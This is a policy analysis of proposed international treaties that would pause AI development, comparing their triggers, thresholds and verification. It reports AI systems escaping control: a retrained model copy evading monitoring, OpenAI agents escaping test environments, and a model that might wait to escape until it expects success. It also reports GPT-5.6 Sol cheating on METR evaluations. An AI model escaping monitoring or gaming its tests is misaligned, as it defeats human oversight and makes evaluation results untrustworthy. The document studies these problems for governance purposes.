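A private auditor visits the company. The auditor's staff try to copy the weights from outside, read the emergency procedures and ask engineers what they would do about a worrying test result. The American institute approves a schedule for testing the model during training. It finds nothing serious in the first two tests. For the third, the institute's staff retrain a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses requests. In a few attempts out of a hundred, the copy installs itself on another machine and gets past the monitoring software.

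The institute asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set limit. The company replies that the model did this only after retraining, on a test network with weaker monitoring than the company's own. The institute's staff are not convinced, but they cannot show that the model is dangerous.

The treaty's recommendations give the AI safety institutes two different standards. The first says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so doubt would be enough to hold it back. The second has states pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which seems to require a finding of danger. A model with unclear test results would therefore be held back under the first standard but might not trigger a pause under the second. Anthropic has had such results, and found that its tests often left it unable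 to say whether a model had reached a threshold. A treaty would have to settle how to treat unclear results, and that choice would probably affect more training runs than the level of the compute threshold.

If the institute resolves the doubt against the company, it informs the government, which orders the company to stop. Other signatories watch for signs that the data centre is still training the model, and their institutes accept the American finding, probably without having seen the weights.

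The order covers only one model, so a Chinese company with a similar model at the same stage can continue until a Chinese institute reaches its own verdict. Under the article's wording, China would also have to halt any potentially unsafe training. The paper's narrower rule is easier to justify case by case because it stops only developers whose models have failed. But it leaves each government to worry that the developer who stops will be the one with the strictest evaluator, the same worry that led Anthropic to drop its own promise.

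The recommendations contain no procedure for restarting, but they imply that the company may resume once it convinces the institute, perhaps by improving its monitoring or retraining the model to remove the behaviour.

The model might also never have gone through the process. Google, for instance, trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider would report a run, and the authorities would have to learn of it from chip purchases, energy use or inspections. A company with a more efficient training method might reach the same abilities below the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to revise the threshold for this reason, but the revision would come after somebody had found the method.

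### What 0.002 percent a year would require

The article's limit equals 2 in 100,000, or one loss of control in 50,000 years of running a model. Barten describes it as the safety threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors, but gives no source. Scholefield and colleagues cite a different figure, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage (serious damage to a reactor's fuel). The article's limit is five times stricter.

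Core damage and loss of control also differ in severity. Core damage can be largely contained, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, when part of the core melted but the containment building held back most of the radioactive material. Barten fears that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. If it always did, a yearly risk of 0.002 percent among eight billion people would amount to an expected 160,000 deaths a year from one model. The limit also applies to each developer's model separately, so ten models running at the limit for 50 years would together carry a risk of about 1 percent. Someone who accepts the article's premises about extinction could therefore find the limit too loose, even though it looks impossibly tight to a developer.

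A developer might try to prove compliance by running the model for long enough without an event. If the true yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* × *p* is about 3. So after *n* event-free years, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the risk is below 0.00002 would take about 150,000 system-years. By the same method, the American reactor goal would take 30,000 reactor-years. Even at 50 percent confidence, a developer would need about 35,000 system-years.

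Running 150,000 copies for a single year would not solve the problem, because the rule assumes that each year of operation is an independent trial, and copies of one model share the same weights and faults. The developer would also learn only about that model, just as it was preparing to train a stronger one. Worse, if the model behaved well because it had no opportunity to escape, its clean record would be little evidence of what it would do if it had the opportunity.

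Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of a rare accident without tens of thousands of years of observation. They divide the accident into the failures that have to happen together, estimate how often each one happens, and multiply. An AI developer could do something similar. Suppose a model tries to escape about once a year and has to get past three barriers, say an isolated network, a monitoring system and a shutdown procedure, and that each one stops all but 1 attempt in 37. If the barriers fail independently, the model gets past all three in about 1 attempt in 50,000, which is the article's limit. By the rule of three, a developer could establish each barrier's rate with about 110 staged attempts if the barrier stops them all, so about 330 tests would replace 150,000 years of observation.

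The calculation depends on the three barriers failing independently. Suppose there were a 1 percent chance that some unknown flaw let the model through all of them. The yearly risk would then be at least 1 percent, 500 times the limit of 1 in 50,000, however well each barrier performed in its own tests. Pumps and valves sometimes fail together too, but a capable model might actively look for ways to make the barriers fail. OpenAI's test agents escaped its research environments through unknown flaws of this kind in September 2026, so an estimate of 1 in 50,000 would have had little support that month.

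A safety case could rely on different evidence, for instance that the model is unable to escape at all. According to research that Scholefield and colleagues cite, developers may use evaluations to make this argument in the short term, and in the longer term may be able to offer mathematical models or formal proofs. The British institute and GovAI have published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Relying on evaluations is sensible for weak models, but the British institute has also warned that they cannot yet certify a system as safe. A model's failure on a recent test does not establish that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000.

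The remaining option, expert judgment, would give a number quickly, but probably one above the limit. On the podcast Barten cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, and called it probably realistic. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1 percent a year, or about 50 times the article's limit. Ord's estimate covers all AI, so the comparison with one model is loose. Barten and Meindertsma had also quoted Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying in 2023 that he had met nobody at an AI laboratory who put the risk of a next-generation model "blowing up the planet" below 1 percent.

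Read literally, the limit would block almost every advanced general-purpose model. The word "say" suggests that Barten meant the figure as an illustration, and it doesn't appear in the paper, which allows the institutes to demand safety cases against "quantified levels" of risk but doesn't require them to. This is an improvement, because an institute that had to enforce 0.002 percent would either block everything or accept figures it had no reason to believe.

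### Objections from readers, and the replies

Barten shared the article on two online forums where people discuss AI risk. One reader complained that its original headline promised a solution while the text left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. Barten, who posts as Otto, answered that TIME had chosen the headline, and he changed it on the forum. He wrote that he aimed to outline a solution and that others would have to fill in a lot, "including the crucial question of when to pause". A treaty that doesn't answer that question obliges nobody to do anything. The paper did not answer it either, but it gave the institutes a reason to be involved when it came up.

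A blunter reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope that everyone could stop there. The paper partly addresses this, because the supervision it proposes would begin long before that point and give governments practice in working together. But supervision would not slow anyone down on the way, and a developer with good audit results could approach the danger at full speed. On the podcast, Barten defended the plan more generally by saying he hoped capabilities would improve gradually, making the public and experts more cautious along the way. He acknowledged that fast progress would be quite dangerous.

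The same reader wanted to know how the signatories would verify each other's compliance, which the article covers in one sentence. The paper does answer this, by combining chip records, remote monitoring and inspections. Scholefield and colleagues rank verification methods by feasibility, with customs and financial intelligence first and monitoring devices in the chips last, because the devices still need research. The podcast host raised a harder version of the question, saying that nuclear weapons have spread despite the treaties against them and that AI capabilities are harder to detect. Barten replied that a world with treaties is much better than one without, and counted nuclear non-proliferation as more or less a success. He is right that a treaty can be worth having even if some states evade it, but that defence is weaker for a treaty meant to prevent something that only has to happen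 once.

When the paper appeared, a reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's post doubted that the dominant countries would give up their lead, citing how hard it is to get large polluters to accept serious carbon limits. The reader suggested that the European Union, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations might lead instead. Barten thanked the reader for an interesting approach but did not discuss it further.

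Many researchers hope to protect people by building aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. In another exchange, under the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten argued that this is not enough in a world with many powerful systems, because somebody will eventually build an unaligned one, and aligned AI can help only if defending is easier than attacking. If a conditional treaty prevented all unsafe projects, he wrote, neither alignment nor an advantage for defenders would be needed. This holds only while the pause lasts. To end it, a developer would have to convince an institute that its model was safe, and it is hard to see how it could do that for a very capable model without solving something close to alignment.

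### What has followed

In May 2025 the group argued for the treaty in *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a South China Morning Post op-ed written as the two countries were cutting tariffs on each other. The group wanted China to join the international network of AI safety institutes, and proposed using control over computing power to make developers cooperate with the institutes. It also claimed that a conditional treaty solves "the timing problem", because states do not have to agree on when human-level AI will arrive. They would still have to recognise its approach early enough to act.

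Later work considered what to do if prevention fails. In July 2025 Barten and Martin published *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, which divides the possible defences against an AI powerful enough to take over into those that work before it first pursues a goal and those that work afterwards. The group had listed this research as a follow-up project when it published the treaty paper. In November Barten posted an essay whose title describes hardening society against an AI takeover as difficult but worth attempting.

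The publication closest to the missing trigger is TakeOverBench, a benchmark for AI takeover that Barten, again as Otto, announced on 22 January 2026. To decide what "too close" means, an institute would need measurements like these and an agreed score at which to stop. Barten's forum posts between the treaty paper and that announcement include no draft treaty text.

Some of the people Barten's article described as thinking in similar directions have since asked for more than he did. One is Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, Miotti called on governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and argued that pacing would not protect against extinction. Like Barten, he would let other AI development continue. But his ban depends on the kind of system a developer is trying to build,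 so it doesn't need an institute to announce that the danger is close.

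## What the trigger could be: capability, computing power, estimated risk or incident

Barten left it to AI safety institutes to determine when AI had come "too close" to loss of control. Others have proposed more definite triggers: a dangerous ability found in testing, a training run above a set amount of computing power, or an estimate that the risk has grown too large. A halt could also follow an incident, as one did at OpenAI in 2026. The choice of trigger affects how early a halt would begin and how easily a government could dispute that it was due.

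### A dangerous ability

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme based on capability tests. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model has one, it fails the test and its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the finding and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and the developers resume only once they reach set safety thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list abilities that such tests might cover, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons, long-term planning and AI development.

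The companies' scaling policies don't require other developers to stop when one company reaches a threshold. When OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, the designation bound only OpenAI. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the same finding would have stopped related work at every participating company, and OpenAI would have lost little ground by reporting it. Such a scheme would address much of Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its own promise to pause.

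It is hard to say how much work counts as related, because skill at finding software flaws grows out of general programming skill. Astra's rivals would have shelved a few security projects on a narrow reading and stopped almost all training on a broad one.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but warn about antitrust law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A legal duty largely solves that problem, but a national law does not bind foreign developers,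 so governments would need an international agreement of the kind Barten wants.

A capability trigger would catch a dangerous model regardless of its size or training method, provided testers looked for the right ability and the model displayed it. The trigger would come late, because a test can find an ability only after someone has built a model that has it, and stopping further work does not remove that model. A trigger set at OpenAI's Critical threshold would have missed the models behind the July 2026 breach.

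### Red lines and the end-of-2026 deadline

Scientists and campaigners have tried to name the abilities that should be off limits. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued from Beijing in 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, covers systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their developers. The signatories want developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

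A strict reading of the Beijing statement would put the burden of proof on developers. They would have to wait until they could convincingly demonstrate safety, even if nobody had found anything wrong, whereas *Coordinated Pausing* lets work continue until a test finds a problem. Few developers could offer a mathematical proof of safety today, so the statement's effect would depend on how rigorous the tests had to be.

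The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to governments. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed.

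The campaign endorses no particular line. It offers examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and others concern what a system can do. Among the latter, the examples on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction would forbid the release or deployment of a dangerous system, so a company could presumably continue developing one in private. Two others would also forbid development, and could therefore trigger a halt. They cover systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control. But a company that authorises its model to work on the next model would not cross the line on self-improvement.

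The organisers set out diplomatic steps towards their deadline, and governments have missed the first ones. Their plan was for states to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. The 86 countries that signed the summit's statement made no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

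The organisers then hoped that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would set clear and verifiable lines in its closing document. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the dialogue by calling for far-reaching controls, dpa-AFX reported in *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, but the campaign is still waiting for those lines. The next dialogue is in May 2027.

The campaign's goal for the end of the year was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. Two documents, neither of them a treaty, come somewhere near the second. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. French President Emmanuel Macron says that 18 heads of state and government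 and 11 AI leaders have signed his Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

On 23 November, at a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). That period would end almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Two days before the summit, negotiators on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, agreed to keep talking until 2028 without promising binding rules (CNA's *Nations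 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

The organisers see another kind of progress in their six workshops, held in five countries, where participants kept arriving at the same six areas of concern, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and help with weapons of mass destruction. The participants agreed on topics, but a trigger needs agreement on a level within a topic, such as how much help a model may give to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The Seoul summit of 2024 had already left governments with the task of agreeing on such levels.

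### Computing power

Before starting a training run, a developer can estimate how many calculations it will use, but nobody can confidently predict what the resulting model will be able to do. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use training compute as the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they write that they would rather limit AI by what it can do. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

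The limits that Scholefield and colleagues collected differ by a factor of ten thousand, mostly because the proposals call for different things to happen above the limit.

The lowest figure is from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti, who now runs ControlAI. It sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety rules such as security requirements and outside audits. Its ban starts at 10²⁴. Robert Trager and colleagues also suggest 10²⁴, but as the threshold for requiring a licence. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. PauseAI (2024) would permit training above 10²⁵ only if the developer could guarantee safety. It would apply the same rule to models with more than a trillion parameters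 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and to any model that its developer expects to surpass GPT-4.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Dividing these estimates by each limit shows how far developers have gone relative to that limit.

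| Proposal | Limit in FLOP | Above the limit | GPT-4, times the limit | Grok 4, times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | Regulation | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only | 200 | 5,000 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Licence | 20 | 500 |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | Ban | 20 | 500 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | 20 | 500 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Training only with guaranteed safety | 2 | 50 |
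| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | 0.8 | 20 |

GPT-4 was out before Miotti, PauseAI or Scher and colleagues published these texts, and it exceeds every limit except Bilge's upper one. Grok 4 exceeds them all. A government that signed one of the bans today would have to stop its leading developers on the day the ban took effect. These limits therefore work as unconditional halts, although they are written as thresholds, because they require developers to return to levels they passed years ago.

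Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties have made states give up weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. AI models are harder to withdraw because they are easier to copy. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which anyone can download. Miotti's draft would prohibit even possessing and using such models, which would mean withdrawing products that ordinary people rely on. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people using models whose weights are already public, so they would leave those models in use and ban only large modifications.

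### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The institute's draft has the most detailed compute rules of the group. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a finished model, and the draft counts all new training of pre-agreement models as post-training. Without the post-training limit, developers could keep improving Grok 4 indefinitely without starting a new model.

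Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. Below 10²², no one needs permission. States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities.

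The draft also provides for a conditional pause on the runs that its unconditional halt still permits. If monitoring of one of these runs reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agreement's technical body can order that run, or a whole class of runs, to stop until it considers them safe to continue. Scholefield and colleagues give AI safety institutes a very similar power, but the draft's version applies only to models much smaller than today's frontier models.

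Scher and colleagues expect the larger halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. Their suggested conditions for ending it include an alignment research field with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. Miotti's draft is less detailed and would let an international agency lift the ban once the agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

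### How a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year because developers find better training methods. After t years, a limit of C FLOP therefore permits a model as capable as one that would have needed C × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start.

Suppose a limit of 10²⁴ operations had applied to training runs from July 2025, the release date of Grok 4, which was trained with 500 times as much. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, as it has historically, a developer could match Grok 4 within the limit after log₃ 500, or about 5.7, years. The limit would have postponed Grok 4's level of ability until early 2031, which is a long delay but much shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind.

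GPT-4 used about 20 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computing power needed falls threefold each year, a twentyfold saving takes about 2.7 years (log₃ 20). By this trend, a developer could have trained a model as capable as GPT-4 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2025, around the time Scher and colleagues published the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, gives a rough check. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of what GPT-4 used. The trend predicts a 6.8-fold saving (3¹·⁷⁵) over that time, and DeepSeek-V3 was probably the more capable model.

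To hold the permitted level of capability steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After a little over four years the limit would be 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips, costing about $500,000 in total in 2025, can reach in about a week. A small company could then do in a week what the agreement had at first forbidden everyone to do, and inspectors would have to look for far smaller machines.

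The threefold rate is an average, and progress can jump. The transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. But developers find many improvements by running large experiments, so a halt on large runs would probably slow the trend. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on that slowdown, so they would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. PauseAI suggests that governments consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods.

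Miotti relies on revising the limit. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, but on the historical trend the limit would by then be only a third as strict. In the institute's draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. A disagreement therefore favours whichever government wants more AI, because it restores the old limit, which is always weaker than it was when they signed.

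The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, another of Scher and colleagues' precedents, did not have this problem, because better bomb design does not change the size of a 150-kiloton explosion.

A compute limit could still trigger a conditional pause if states set it above today's largest training runs, for example at 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI has found that training compute for frontier models grows four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the limit about two years after Grok 4. Training methods would by then be nine times as efficient, so the first model to reach the limit would have about 180 times the effective compute of Grok 4. The trigger would be easy to measure, but states would have little idea what the model that set it off could do.

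### Estimated risk

Computing power and test scores are proxies for the chance of a disaster, which is what governments want to limit. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues make risk itself the trigger in their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, the plan sets two levels. Only an international joint laboratory may develop a model whose risk rises above the "tolerable" level, and nobody may develop one above the "unacceptable" level "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

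A trigger based on estimated risk can account for much more than a model's capabilities. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 gave some idea of the evidence it could use, including a model's capabilities and tendencies, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how widely people use it (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). The same model is more dangerous on a badly protected network than on an isolated one. An honest estimate of risk might have led OpenAI to act before the July breach. This trigger also suggests a condition for restarting development, because a developer can lower the estimate by improving its safeguards.

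A trigger based on estimated risk is hard to apply because nobody can observe risk directly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' levels are qualitative, and applying a number such as Barten's 0.002 percent a year would require evidence that no developer has. Expert opinion is a poor substitute because experts disagree so much. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that wanted to continue development could choose experts who gave low estimates, and there would be no test score or chip count to check those estimates against.

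A framework convention adds its own delay because states first sign a treaty with broad obligations, then negotiate protocols that fill in the details, as they did on climate change. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour this approach for AI, recommend listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. That would help, but a state could still sign the convention and then dispute the meaning of "unacceptable" for years while development continued.

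### An incident

The last kind of trigger is harm that has already happened, or a near miss. The treaties from Miotti, PauseAI, and Scher and colleagues are all based on other triggers. Companies have come closest to using this one, because OpenAI's largest interruptions of 2026 followed misbehaviour by its own models.

An incident is comparatively easy to observe, and it persuades people who distrust forecasts. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill, the UN envoy, told Goldberg that concern over AI models hacking into websites led to the Bridgetown summit. So governments were meeting about the July breach four months after it happened, but they had not planned to negotiate anything, and nobody stopped developing AI as a result.

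Some of the mechanisms an incident trigger would need are under discussion. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Amodei asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents, and China's ambassador called for emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Guterres also wants states to report serious incidents across borders. Governments would learn of incidents under these proposals, but none of the proposals includes a duty to halt. A useful addition would be the requirement in Miotti's draft that states develop emergency plans for quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model, and test them regularly.

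One objection to an incident trigger is that it acts only after harm has occurred. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers of the red-lines campaign, said at its launch that "the goal is not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent irreversible risks (HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)). An incident trigger can still prevent a catastrophe if a smaller accident happens first. Suppose accidents big enough to set off a halt are nine times as frequent as catastrophes, and both happen at random. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then 1 in 10. To reduce it to 1 in 100, the smaller accidents would have to be 99 times as frequent.

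That calculation treats accidents as chance events. A model that aimed to escape human control, and could predict that a failed attempt would stop its development, might wait until it expected to succeed. There would then be few small accidents to learn from in the case that worries Barten most.

Governments can catch more warnings by counting near misses as triggers, but that brings back disputes over judgement. OpenAI's models alone would have stopped the whole industry more than once in 2026 if every escape from a test environment counted, but none of the OpenAI incidents described above would have qualified if only deaths counted. Counting near misses also gives companies a reason not to report them, because a developer that did so would halt itself and everyone else, whereas an airline that reports a near miss does not normally ground the whole industry.

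### The proposals compared

The proposals also differ in who decides that the trigger has been met and in what would let work resume.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Developers, a shared auditor or the law, depending on the version | Certain work at the developer, and related work at the others | Developers reach set safety thresholds |
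| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | A system crosses an agreed red line | Governments, with an independent body to oversee them | Whatever the line prohibits, in some cases only deployment | Left to negotiators |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP, or human-level AI at any size | States, and later an international agency | Development, possession and use | Agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
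| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP, a trillion parameters, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | International AI safety agency | Training | Guaranteed safety |
| Scher and colleagues, main halt | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Larger runs, and research towards superintelligence | Suggested: proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
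| Scher and colleagues, smaller runs | Worrying capabilities or behaviour | Technical body, subject to the same vetoes | One run or a class of runs | Technical body considers it safe |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Unacceptable" risk | Probably for later protocols to settle | Development by anyone | Adequate safety and control mechanisms |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute limit | AI safety institutes | Development of that model | Implied: the institute is convinced |

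## How a crossing would be detected, and who would declare it

An inspector can count chips and hours to establish whether a developer has passed a compute limit. For the other triggers, somebody has to examine a model or an accident, judge how serious it is and announce whether the threshold has been crossed. Companies do this for themselves today. A treaty would need a method that governments accept even when the result requires their own developers to stop, and a body to apply it.

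### From a test score to a finding

Evaluators first choose tasks that represent the ability they are worried about, such as questions about viruses or a practice network to break into. They try to get the model's best performance with prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. Then they score its attempts and compare the result with a level set in advance. Finally, they have to infer what the score means outside the test, for instance how much further a terrorist would get with this model than with a search engine. A developer that dislikes the finding can dispute any of these steps.

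A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has the ability to do so, but failure does not reliably show that a model lacks it, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a government deciding whether to let development continue would want an upper bound. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2 percent in a published test on one kind of software flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, later reached 71 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and better tools, as Luca Righetti (2024) recounts in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. The increase came partly from the newer model and partly from the tools, in unknown proportions.

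*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out two premises on which arguments for a model's safety often rely. The first is that if a model does not show a dangerous ability in tests, it probably cannot use that ability to do harm. Weak testing undermines this premise. The second is that evaluators will see early signs before a model becomes dangerous, but a sudden jump in ability could leave them no such warning. A conditional pause depends on both premises, because developers continue until someone sees a warning sign.

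The British institute warned in 2024 that evaluations cannot certify safety, a warning Scholefield and colleagues quote. Evaluators outside government have since become more sceptical. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. A model may also behave differently in a test than elsewhere.

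### Tests that would persuade a government

Righetti's main complaint is about the opposite result, when a model passes. His example is biological weapons. Some models scored among the top 1 percent of Biology Olympiad contestants, but sceptics answered that anyone could look up the answers. The British institute then used harder questions, and the models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question and could search online. Sceptics could reply that knowing facts is different from running a laboratory. On a further test, about finding what had gone wrong in an experiment, models did much worse than researchers, who could use tools that the models lacked.

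Even if the next model also passes that test, a beginner using it might not know what to ask, or might contaminate the sample. Righetti concludes that failure suggests a model is safe, but "if it succeeds, it's still not clear whether it's actually dangerous". Because a score can depend heavily on the tools, even failure is weak evidence of safety. Tests of this kind can therefore leave a government unable to prove either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

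He warned in 2024 that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action. The ambiguous biology results that Anthropic reported in February 2026 fit his warning.

Righetti suggests starting with a test that would convince people and working backwards. In his hypothetical "gold standard", a large group of non-experts tries to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each gets $50,000, a secure laboratory like one somebody might build in a garage, and perhaps three months, with a large prize for success. If the AI group did much better, he thinks, experts and officials could agree that companies should spend heavily to reduce the risk. Even if that trial is impractical, he wants people to agree in advance on tests hard and realistic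 enough to justify action.

A trial with small groups could miss a real effect. Suppose 5 percent of people would succeed with the internet alone and 15 percent with the model. With 20 people in each group, the expected result is one success against three, a gap that chance could easily produce. To have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the trial would need about 140 people in each group. Grants to participants would then total $14 million, before the cost of prizes and laboratories. That is expensive for a test, but Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

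The greater difficulty is that trials take time, and stronger models can come out before one ends, as happened during the trial Anthropic supported. States could freeze development until a trial ended, but that would mean pausing on the suspicion of a crossing, which the trial was supposed to make unnecessary.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a frightening result. Righetti asks whether it would be enough for 5 percent of participants to succeed, or 50 percent. One reader asked what would happen if both groups did well, and the reply was that the world would have a serious problem that safeguards on AI models could do little about. Another reader doubted that the need for laboratory skill protects anyone for long, since many people have worked in a laboratory for a month and could teach a beginner. If that reader is right, the easier tests that models already pass should worry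 governments more than Righetti allows.

The trial has no obvious counterpart for loss of control, the main danger Barten's treaty addresses. Volunteers can make a harmless virus, but evaluators cannot let a model actually escape to measure how likely that is, so they have to rely on staged attempts or indirect measures of ability.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a trigger at 24 hours

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known indirect measures. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself runs. The measure is an attractive trigger because it gives one number in familiar units, and long horizons would matter for recursive self-improvement.

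In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing exploits to learn about the tests that would grade it. METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

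| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval | Halt at 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
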